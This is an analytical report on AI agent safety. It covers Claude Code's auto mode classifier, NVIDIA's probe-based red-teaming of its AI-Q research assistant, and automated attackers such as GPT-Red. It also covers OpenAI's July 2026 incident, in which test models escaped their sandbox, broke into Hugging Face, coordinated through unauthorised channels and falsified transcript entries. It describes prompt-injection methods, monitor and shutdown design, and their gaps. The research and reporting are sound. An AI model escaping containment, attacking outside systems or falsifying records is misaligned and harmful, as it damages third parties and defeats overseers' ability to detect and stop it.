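Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, and that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests. The safety data shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, since Anthropic published the unflattering 17% figure itself and paid outsiders to attack the classifier. But Anthropic designed or commissioned every favourable comparison between auto mode and manual approval described here.

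### The current default and when to leave it

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described the feature as a research preview that users had to switch on, and recommended running it in isolated environments. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

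According to the current documentation, auto mode is the default on every plan and cloud provider for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, starting with Claude Code version 2.1.283. Users who had chosen a different mode keep it unless they agree to switch, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Organisations with the settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start with manual approval, as do unattended runs in recent versions. In those runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged for it in advance.

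Anthropic says in the documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. The August article recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The testers in Anthropic's study missed 86% of dangerous commands, but they were answering one prompt after another on a project that wasn't theirs. The advice is for someone who knows the system and has only a few important actions to check. The study had no group of careful reviewers, so it can't show how much better such a person would do.

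Some customers already divide their work this way. Kunsman checks production changes himself, while engineers at Nuro and Garner Health must approve any message auto mode sends to other people. Customers also use safeguards besides the classifier. Nuro's engineers use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, and Gusto sets limits on its connected tools that apply before auto mode makes any decision.

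The advice depends on users knowing when the stakes are high. Jer Crane's agent at PocketOS was doing a routine task in a test environment, so Crane would have had no reason to leave auto mode. Under Anthropic's rules, the classifier should block searches for other credentials and deletions of stored data that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. Auto mode might well have stopped the deletion, though less reliably than a token with narrower permissions would have.

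## Adversarial testing of NVIDIA's research assistant

Most tests of Claude Code's auto mode scored a single decision to block or allow an action. An attack can also pass through several steps of an agent's work before it does harm, and each step may weaken or strengthen it. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) traced attacks through NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which writes reports from web pages and a user's own documents. They work at NVIDIA and at Lakera, which sells security testing for AI.

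AI-Q works in a fixed order. It turns the user's request into search queries, finds sources and summarises them. A "reflect" step then runs more searches to improve the summary, and a final step formats the report. AI-Q searches the user's documents with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The model never chooses which tool to use or what to do next, so AI-Q has much less autonomy than Codex or Claude Code. The fixed order makes attacks easier to follow, but the test results may not apply to agents that plan their own steps.

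### Why test the whole workflow

A developer who tests only the model sends it prompts and grades the answers. This misses text that enters later, such as a web page with hidden instructions, and what other software does with the model's mistakes. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a user asks an agent to "plan my day efficiently", and the agent cancels a doctor's appointment to make room for work. A chatbot that interpreted the request the same way would only have suggested a bad schedule.

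Testing only the finished product has a different weakness, which is that it may not show why an attack failed. Suppose a tester plants a malicious document among a user's files and the final report comes out clean. The model may have read the planted instructions and ignored them, or the search may have missed the document or ranked it too low for the model to see. If the model never saw the document, the tester has learned nothing about whether it would resist the attack, which might work once someone improves the search.

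### From a list of risks to a test

Ghosh and colleagues start with a taxonomy that sorts risks by where they arise (tools, model, memory or the whole system) and by their impact. They rate choosing the wrong tool as low impact, poisoned memory as medium and a harmful chain of tool calls as high. Some of the ratings are debatable. The taxonomy lists jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, as low impact, but a later table in the paper rates their severity as high.

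They then narrowed the list by considering what AI-Q is for, what it can do, where an attack could enter and what the worst outcome would be. For example, they left out tool misuse because AI-Q's tools can only search. This left 22 scenarios in eight categories.

Their method, Agent Red Teaming via Probes, treats the workflow as a graph of components that pass text to each other. An injection probe intercepts this text and adds an attack. An evaluation probe reads a component's output and scores whether the attack has worked so far. In AI-Q, they placed injection probes at the user's request, for direct attacks, and at the search results, for indirect ones. They placed evaluation probes after each of the three writing steps: summarise, reflect and finalise. Because the indirect attacks go straight into the search results, these tests cover only what AI-Q does with a malicious source once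 the search has found it.

Each scenario combined one injection point with a goal and a scoring rule. Eight scenarios were direct, such as asking for help making an illegal drug. The other 14 were indirect, and their goals included false financial figures, biased medical advice and links that send the user's details to an outsider. In the indirect scenarios, the user made a harmless request for a report on either cystic fibrosis, with 43 medical papers to draw on, or Amazon's 2023 finances, with 92 documents.

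Human red-teamers wrote the first attacks for each scenario, which confirmed that the goal was achievable. Lakera's software then generated variations. Each scenario had 21 attacks, and AI-Q ran five times against each attack, for a total of 2,310 runs. Each run received three scores, giving 6,930 measurements.

The scores run from 0 (the attack failed) to 1 (it fully succeeded). A few scenarios used simple text matching, but in most, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acted as a judge and gave 0, 0.5 or 1. In a link scenario, for instance, a link without the user's details earned 0.5. On a sample of 99 final reports, the judge gave the same score as a person 76.8% of the time and was within half a point 98% of the time. Its average score was slightly lower than the human average (0.27 compared with 0.30), so the published scores may understate the risk a little.

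### How attacks changed from step to step

| Type of attack | Average score after summarising | Average score after finalising |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (user's request) | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Indirect (search results) | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Indirect attacks became weaker at each step, with reflecting and finalising each removing about a third of the remaining risk. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as "a 68% and 65% reduction in risk", but those figures match the results only if they are the shares of risk that remained. Multiplying the initial risk of 0.38 by 0.68 gives about 0.26 after the reflect step, and multiplying that by 0.65 gives 0.17 at the end. Actual reductions of 68% and 65% would have left only 0.04.

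A likely reason is that a planted instruction has nothing to do with the report's subject. If a search result tells AI-Q to include a link that carries the user's email address, the first summary may contain the link, but the model may drop it as irrelevant in any later rewrite. In one published run, however, the final report had a whole section for the links, with the user's details filled in.

With a direct attack, the harmful request is the subject of the report, so every later step works towards fulfilling it. Scores for direct attacks went from 0.42 to 0.44, which suggests that the later steps gave no protection. Ghosh and colleagues say the attacks grew stronger, but the rise is too small to be sure of with a judge this imprecise. The drug requests scored about 0.6 at all three steps, and attempts to extract private data also scored among the highest. Scores for memory poisoning and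 unfinished tasks were comparatively low.

In 19 of the 22 scenarios, at least one of the 105 runs fully succeeded, which the averages don't show. An attacker who can plant many documents, or a user who can keep rewording a request, may need only one success.

### What the mitigations achieved

For the first mitigation, Ghosh and colleagues told the model in the finalising step not to include links or phrases unrelated to the topic. This cut the average score by about half in a small group of indirect scenarios where AI-Q had done badly. Every scenario in the group still succeeded at least once, as one would expect from a written instruction. They did not measure how much the instruction reduced the reports' usefulness. The reduction could be significant, because a research report needs links to its sources and a cautious model might remove good ones.

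A second experiment used 2,200 harmful requests disguised as scientific research, 200 in each of 11 categories such as violence, hate and unauthorised advice. This time the defences were rules in the prompts for the first two writing steps and, in the last step, a guard model, which is a small model trained to recognise harmful text. Together they reduced the share of successful attacks from 24.0% to 3.7%, or from about 528 attacks to 81. The totals don't show how much each defence contributed. Requests involving personal information or unauthorised advice still succeeded often enough that Ghosh and colleagues recommend further layers of defence.

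They also measured how far each attack spread, as the share of the workflow's stages in which it succeeded. The defences lowered this share in every category, but it can mislead when read alone. In a five-stage workflow, an attack that appears only in the final report scores 0.2 but reaches the user, while one that affects the first three stages and then disappears scores 0.6 without reaching the user.

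Ghosh and colleagues report "minimal degradation in task completion" and an acceptable delay but give no figures for either, so it is unclear how often the defences blocked legitimate research on topics such as hate speech or drug treatment. They released logs of 10,796 runs, including some with harmless requests, which other researchers could use to begin checking this.

Those logs also made the experiments possible, because they let the testers score each intermediate step and not only the final report. The scores then helped the testers decide where to put the defences. This supports using tests, records and limits together, at least for an agent whose steps are as easy to separate as AI-Q's.

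### Repeating tests before each release

A new model, prompt or tool can undo a defence. Engineers check for this with regression tests, which they rerun after a change. Lakera has contributed a version of its method to NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit, which is software for building agents. With it, developers record a baseline, add a defence, rerun the same scenarios and compare the scores. The results also show whether an attack works every time or only occasionally.

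Occasional failures are easy to miss. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance that five runs will all look safe. A team that blocks a release whenever an attack succeeds should therefore fix the number of runs in advance, or a faulty version may pass by luck. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, suggest choosing release criteria to suit each use of an agent and counting broken constraints and gaps in the log.

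MiDojo, a testing tool described by Red Hat (2026), keeps its test tasks separate from its library of attacks, so developers can add new attacks without changing the tasks. It scores resistance to the attack separately from completion of the user's task, which would have shown how much NVIDIA's first mitigation interfered with users' tasks.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend running adversarial tests in a sandbox cut off from outside networks, both before release and periodically afterwards. The isolation protects other people's systems from the tests, a danger that became clear at OpenAI in July 2026.

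### Trial runs with side effects blocked

Regression tests cover only situations that someone thought to include. To see how a new version handles ordinary work, a team can run it on copies of real requests in a trial often called a dry run or shadow run. The harness lets the agent read data but intercepts calls that would have outside effects, such as sending a message or making a payment. It records each intercepted call and returns a simulated result so that the agent can continue. Reviewers can then compare the recorded calls with what the current version, or a person, did for the same request.

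Ghosh and colleagues mention the idea only briefly. They list dry runs as a remedy for faulty tool calls and suggest that their monitoring and defence software could run as "shadow agents" after release. According to NVIDIA's *nat.middleware*, a component of the company's toolkit can modify the inputs and outputs of an agent's functions for red-teaming. A developer could use the same kind of component to intercept a payment and hold it back.

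A trial of AI-Q would be simple, because its tools only search and the team could withhold its reports. An agent that files expense claims is harder to test this way. If the harness blocks a claim and returns "accepted", the agent never receives the warning that the hotel cost too much, so the team can't see how it would respond. Even a web search can have a side effect, because the query may reveal private information. Real requests also contain few attacks, so these trials are better at finding honest mistakes and overeager actions than at measuring security.

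### Automated attackers and human testers

In November 2024, OpenAI reported that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or invented new attacks that didn't work. These tools have since improved a great deal, and by December 2025 OpenAI was using them to find and fix weaknesses in its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attack other models. GPT-Red can usually change one tool result or a few unprotected files. It tries an attack on the target model, observes the result and revises the attack. GPT-Red and the models it attacked improved together during training. GPT-Red earned a reward when a valid attack succeeded, and the other models earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

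OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an automated attacker found a working prompt injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The attacker also practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one. It got the agent running the machine to cut a price to 50 cents, order an expensive item to sell cheaply and cancel another customer's order.

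OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The new model resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's attacks in the test scenarios. OpenAI had kept some strong attacks, some datasets and a whole type of task out of the training, and on these the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. This suggests that the training helped beyond the examples it included, but that a model can still be weak in situations its developer did not train for.

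Automation also saves work. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent that builds and runs attacks from a goal stated in ordinary language. They say it cuts weeks of preparation to hours. They work for Dreadnode, which makes the software. Their case study attacked a standalone model, so it does not show how well the agent tests a workflow like AI-Q's.

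Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would miss, and their comparison used scenarios chosen in advance. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation and limited in attacks that use images. OpenAI said human testers would keep covering both.

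People also chose the scenarios in the NVIDIA study and checked the judge's scores. Ghosh and colleagues hope to automate some of this, for example by having software read an agent's code and propose where to put the probes. But software that reads only the code could miss a danger like PocketOS's overly powerful token.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The main objection to NVIDIA's results is that a real attacker would adapt to the new defences. Ghosh and colleagues call 20 of the 21 attacks in each scenario "adaptive", but they describe only tailoring the attacks to the scenario, not revising them after adding a defence. They accept that success against a fixed set of attacks does not prove security.

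Other studies suggest that adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that none of 12 published defences held up against attackers who adapted to them. In the human-testing part of the study, people succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed attack succeeded in none. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that some defences with low failure rates against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the adaptive attacks ran only on 40 cases selected for being vulnerable.

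The result also depends on the attacker's ability and the number of attempts. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 AI agents share notes while they searched for successful prompt injections. With up to 150 attempts per scenario, attackers based on Google's smaller Gemini Flash models almost never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon. When Argon itself powered the attackers, the target resisted in 87 of 100 scenarios, and with 320 attempts it resisted in only 66. Google had switched off the safeguards outside the model, and an attack counted as successful if it caused any chosen tool call unrelated to the task, even a harmless one. The figures therefore don't measure how often Google's products would cause harm, but they show that a security score means little unless the tester also reports the attacker used and the number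 of attempts allowed.

One reply is that fixed attacks are for comparing versions. If a team changes its attacks and its product at the same time, it can't tell which change affected the score. The team can keep a fixed set for regression tests and use an adaptive attacker separately to look for new weaknesses, much as Apollo Research combined old and new attacks on Claude Code's classifier.

NVIDIA's injection probe also makes the attacker's job easier by automatically placing a malicious page in the search results, where a real attacker would have to find a way to get it in. This could make the scores for indirect attacks too high, while using attacks that didn't adapt could make them too low. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

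Adaptive tests can also create false confidence. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence with an adaptive attack tool, but in most cases the tool never achieved a first success to learn from. The paper concludes that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

The most practical response is to rely less on the model's resistance to attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried more than 20,000 times to get secrets past nine sets of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, though a known secret is unusually easy to search for. After assessing several agents over six months, NVIDIA's red team also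 recommends controls outside the model, including strict access rules, sandboxes and limits on network connections.

For AI-Q, such a control could remove links to any site that isn't on an approved list. This would stop most of the link attacks, however persuasive their wording, but it would also remove some legitimate references. It would not detect a false revenue figure in a report on Amazon.

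## OpenAI's July 2026 test incident and the changes that followed

Adversarial tests can cause harm if the agent being tested escapes. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two months earlier, OpenAI had described how it limits and records its employees' use of Codex, but it ran these tests without several of those safeguards. The incident is therefore better evidence of where OpenAI applied its safeguards than of how well they work.

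### Measuring full ability safely

According to OpenAI's technical report, the ExploitGym test measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking tasks in its products, because with them on, the test would mostly measure the filters. It also let some of the models reason for far longer than its products allow.

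OpenAI left out the filters because it needed to measure full ability, but it left out other safeguards too. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests lacked Auto-review, the second agent that judges risky requests in Codex, and the standing instructions that steer OpenAI's products away from harmful actions. OpenAI's monitors that read models' chain of thought covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not these tests.

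A monitor that only reads a model's reasoning doesn't make the model worse at hacking, so OpenAI could probably have used one without spoiling the measurement. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for tests like these. Auto-review is harder to use in these tests because a denial changes what the model does next, and a strict reviewer might deny the attack the test is meant to measure.

Without these safeguards, the sandbox was almost the only limit on the models, and the test was measuring their skill at getting past limits. Shavit and colleagues had doubted in 2023 that existing sandboxes could hold a highly capable agent. OpenAI had tested this sandbox, but the models found previously unknown flaws. Sealing it completely would have been safer but less realistic, since some tasks need software packages from outside.

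The choice of tasks added to the danger. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and the test's creators suspected that some were impossible. The models rarely gave up, and the longer they could reason, the more likely they were to act outside the permitted limits. Dropping the unsolved tasks would reduce the risk, but then OpenAI couldn't tell when a new model became able to solve them. OpenAI is instead training models to report a broken task or stop safely.

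A UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026 also led to unintended actions involving real accounts and services outside the test, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before its models reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
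|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent communicate through an unauthorised channel and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The warning did not reach the leaders who later handled the 5 July incident |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
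| 11–13 July | Models broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an unknown party | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its models to the break-in | It informed Hugging Face |
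| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly | |

The response on 5 July fixed a security flaw but left the models' behaviour unexplained. The leaders in charge did not know how significant the agents' communication was, so they had little reason to expect the models to look for another way out. According to OpenAI's technical report, such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and recognising it can take several specialist teams. That can't be the whole explanation, because the staff who investigated on 27 June had also discovered the unauthorised communication, so people at OpenAI had seen the behaviour at least twice by 5 July.

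OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August. The shorter one concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says only that they "could have".

OpenAI detected the problem on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, so detection might have taken longer if the agents had not touched them. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings and discovered that some of the same stolen credentials appeared in both investigations. Hugging Face's records helped confirm a connection that OpenAI's monitoring had missed.

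### What hindsight can establish

OpenAI later tested whether the missing safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, adding the software and standing instructions from its products could cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also ran Auto-review on recordings of some runs from the incident, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

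The result for the software and instructions comes from a new evaluation, so it measures how the models behave with those safeguards in place. But even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs many agents at once. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. If that number fell by the same factor, seven would remain. The real number might be lower, since many agents joined only after others had made progress, but one capable agent could still do serious damage.

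The findings about Auto-review and monitoring come from replaying old records. A replay can show that the warning signs were there and that a monitor could detect them, but not what an agent would have done after a denial, because the records contain no denials. The agent might have stopped or looked for a route that the reviewer didn't recognise.

OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitor, so the replay was an easy test. Anthropic's test on 52 overeager actions had a similar weakness. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate, which matters because a model assigned to hack will constantly produce alarming text. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, staff would have to clear 200 false alarms while looking for a real one.

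Even a correct alert achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it. Staff received one on 27 June, investigated it and let the test continue.

The findings support the narrower conclusion that OpenAI had methods that could recognise this behaviour but had not applied them to these tests. To learn whether the methods would catch a different incident, OpenAI would have to stage new incidents without warning the responders and time how long the responders take to stop the run. Ghanem proposed such drills. OpenAI plans tripwires and automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work.

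### New limits and authority to stop

OpenAI now requires code it considers high-risk to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, each of which imitates a separate computer. Network controls apply at two layers, the sandbox and the wider cluster. OpenAI has designed them so that a workload can't loosen its own restrictions and a failure in one layer doesn't give it internet access. It is also isolating or replacing shared services that could provide a route around both layers. Defence in depth relies on layers failing independently, and these changes should bring the system closer to that, unless the two layers share a flaw. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to attack these boundaries regularly.

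OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new monitoring rules. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. For Astra, a more capable model then in development, the requirement covers all tool use. Fast detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it generates text. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

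If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The new rule makes stopping the default when staff are unsure, whereas on 27 June they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

It still relies on their judgement of what counts as a false positive. Someone who traces an attack to a hacking test might reasonably conclude the model is doing its assigned task. To prevent this, the rules have to classify leaving the test's boundaries as serious, whatever the task. OpenAI is drafting escalation triggers that include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between runs, and bypassing another company's security.

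The 30 minutes start when staff receive the page. OpenAI separately aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, because the agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. It would be far too slow to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

OpenAI also plans to specify who can stop a run, who can isolate a system and who can approve a restart. In late August it was still defining which teams must take part. The authority to restart deserves as much care as the authority to stop, because OpenAI paused some tests in early July and resumed them before the right people understood the May warning. Research staff are among those paged, and they may be reluctant to stop an experiment they need. The plan would be stronger if safety staff could stop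 a run without the researchers' agreement.

For now, people stop evaluations manually. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered a page within a short time, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. The first system is easier to justify because it acts only when nobody has responded. Fully automatic shutdown would be faster, but a false alarm could interrupt days of expensive work.

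Any shutdown system also needs a complete list of what is running, as Shavit and colleagues had warned. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. They then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### What the changes cost

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI later described this as a pause in "certain frontier training". On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems, and on 26 August the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

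OpenAI estimates that ongoing monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to generate text, although the figure varies widely between workloads. This is far below the doubling that Shavit and colleagues thought possible, probably because only suspicious activity reaches the investigators that use the most computing power.

OpenAI's total spending can't be calculated from the 20% figure because the company has not said how much of its computing it monitors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said the cost reflected internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all tool use by customers of GPT-6 Astra, at what its safety documentation calls "significant compute cost".

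A competitor that skipped monitoring could run about 20% more work on the same machines, so a company that monitors voluntarily puts itself at a disadvantage. The same spending on monitoring may also become less effective as models change. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Who can read the logs

After 19 July, OpenAI used its records to reconstruct events going back to the spring and to improve its monitors. Outsiders had much less information. Auditability is the degree to which someone other than the operator can establish from records what an agent did and on whose authority. A company with excellent logs can still have poor auditability if nobody else may read them.

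Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, made the first public request for information about the hack of his company. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that on 25 July he asked OpenAI to release the details so that others in the industry could study them. On 10 August Representative Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, and 28 other members of the House asked OpenAI to publish the logs and answer 23 questions within two weeks.

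OpenAI replied on 31 August, mostly by pointing to reports and presentations that it and others had already published. The reply described the company's work on automatic shutdown but did not include the logs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Two days later Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He still wanted to know how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, what prompt the models had received in the test, and whether the company had told law enforcement.

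On 10 September, Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and said the company was reckless to keep testing after it detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

OpenAI would have good reasons not to publish everything. The agents shared working attack methods and stolen credentials with each other, which could help another attacker if published, and the records may contain Hugging Face's private data. But these reasons don't apply to most of Casar's questions. A count of earlier incidents would not help anyone break into a computer, and the test prompt probably wouldn't either. OpenAI could give an outside investigator confidential access to the sensitive material.

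### The outside review

OpenAI did allow one such review. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment and disclosed the terms of the review. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. The reviewers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

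They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, its investigation was adequate or its planned changes would work. The review therefore provides independent evidence about the models but almost none about the organisation. The May warning and the detection on 19 July fell outside the period the review covered.

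The Decoder summarises METR's list of the access that outside investigators need. The table compares that list with the access the reviewers received.

| Access on METR's list | What the reviewers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
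| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to search training data | None, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

Casar dismissed the arrangement, writing that "six days of supervised access is not public release". That is true, but the reviewers learned a good deal that a public release might not have revealed quickly. OpenAI gave them the models' unedited reasoning and invited them back twice when the data proved incomplete. Few members of the public could have analysed the data, since most of the transcripts were extremely long and the reviewers used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI.

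The reviewers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, to get through the material. According to METR's full report (2026), these agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The reviewers found no case of deliberate deception but could not rule it out. Using a model from another company would have reduced this risk.

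The reviewers estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the relevant agent activity from 7 to 13 July. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, in small and fairly obvious experiments. A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because they were false when first recorded. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries unless those logs are separate from the transcripts that the reviewers received.

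OpenAI deserves some credit for voluntarily giving outsiders this much access, but in a voluntary review the company under investigation decides how far it goes. After the Uber crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board could examine the company as well as the car. Nobody with comparable powers has published an investigation of how OpenAI handled the warnings in May and June.

### The European Commission's questions

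The European Commission has more leverage than letter writers do. Its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use. Anthropic received one because a Claude model had attacked three organisations during the company's own tests.

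Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission said only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the EU's AI Act.

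Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. OpenAI says the model behind most of the attack was internal and never on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

A formal investigation could give officials a fuller account of the incident than Congress or the public has received. But The Next Web noted in September that the AI Office publishes nothing about its use of these powers, so Hugging Face and its customers might learn little even if officials received complete answers.

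## Public frameworks and legal duties: Singapore, the EU and the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves which safeguards to build and where to apply them. Governments have begun to say what they expect of such companies, mostly as advice. Singapore has published a detailed guide for organisations that use agents and hosted an international group that agreed on ten principles for managing agents. The EU has binding rules on testing, logging and human oversight, but they cover only some agents and don't apply until December 2027. In the United States, six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and its first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026.

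### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry, presents it as guidance for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds them or buys them. Version 1.5, which IMDA published in May, covers four areas:

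- assessing risks in advance and limiting what the agent can do
- making particular people accountable for the agent, with approval at important steps
- building technical controls, then testing and monitoring the agent
- giving users the information and training they need to use it responsibly

IMDA treats the four areas as a cycle, so an organisation that finds an anomaly during monitoring should revisit its risk assessment and the limits it set for its agents. IMDA also advises using monitoring results to improve later tests. Shavit and colleagues barely discussed this use of logs in 2023.

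Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) introduced its own coding assistants in a similar way, starting with tight limits and loosening them only as its logging and testing improved. In October 2025 it gave two of them to its staff, for use only on less sensitive systems and without connections to outside tools. It then built central logging and a route to approved tools, and tested these controls with red-teaming. By May 2026 it was starting to extend access to other agencies.

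### Levels of human involvement

IMDA describes four levels of human involvement in an agent's work:

- **Agent proposes, human operates.** A person reviews and approves every action.
- **Agent and human collaborate.** The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can take over at any time.
- **Agent operates, human approves.** The agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures, for example before it deletes a database or makes a payment above a set amount.
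- **Agent operates, human observes.** The agent needs no approval, though people may audit its actions afterwards.

Claude Code's old default was close to "agent and human collaborate", since it could read files freely but asked before it changed them or ran commands. Auto mode is harder to place, because a model makes nearly all the approval decisions. If only human approval counts, auto mode is mostly "agent operates, human observes", the least supervised level. Yet in Anthropic's August study, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. More human involvement doesn't always make a product safer, so a company also needs to know how well its approvers, whether people or models, catch dangerous actions.

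### Kinds of control

IMDA prefers controls that work the same way every time, especially for high-risk actions. These include structural controls, such as never giving the agent a dangerous tool, and rule-based controls, such as a cap on how often it can use a permitted one. Prompt-level controls are instructions that the model may not follow, and they tend to vary from one user to the next. Model-based controls, such as a classifier, suit risks that are hard to capture in a fixed rule. Harmful content, for example, takes too many forms for a list of banned words to catch. Where a company has to rely on less dependable controls, IMDA advises more monitoring or human review.

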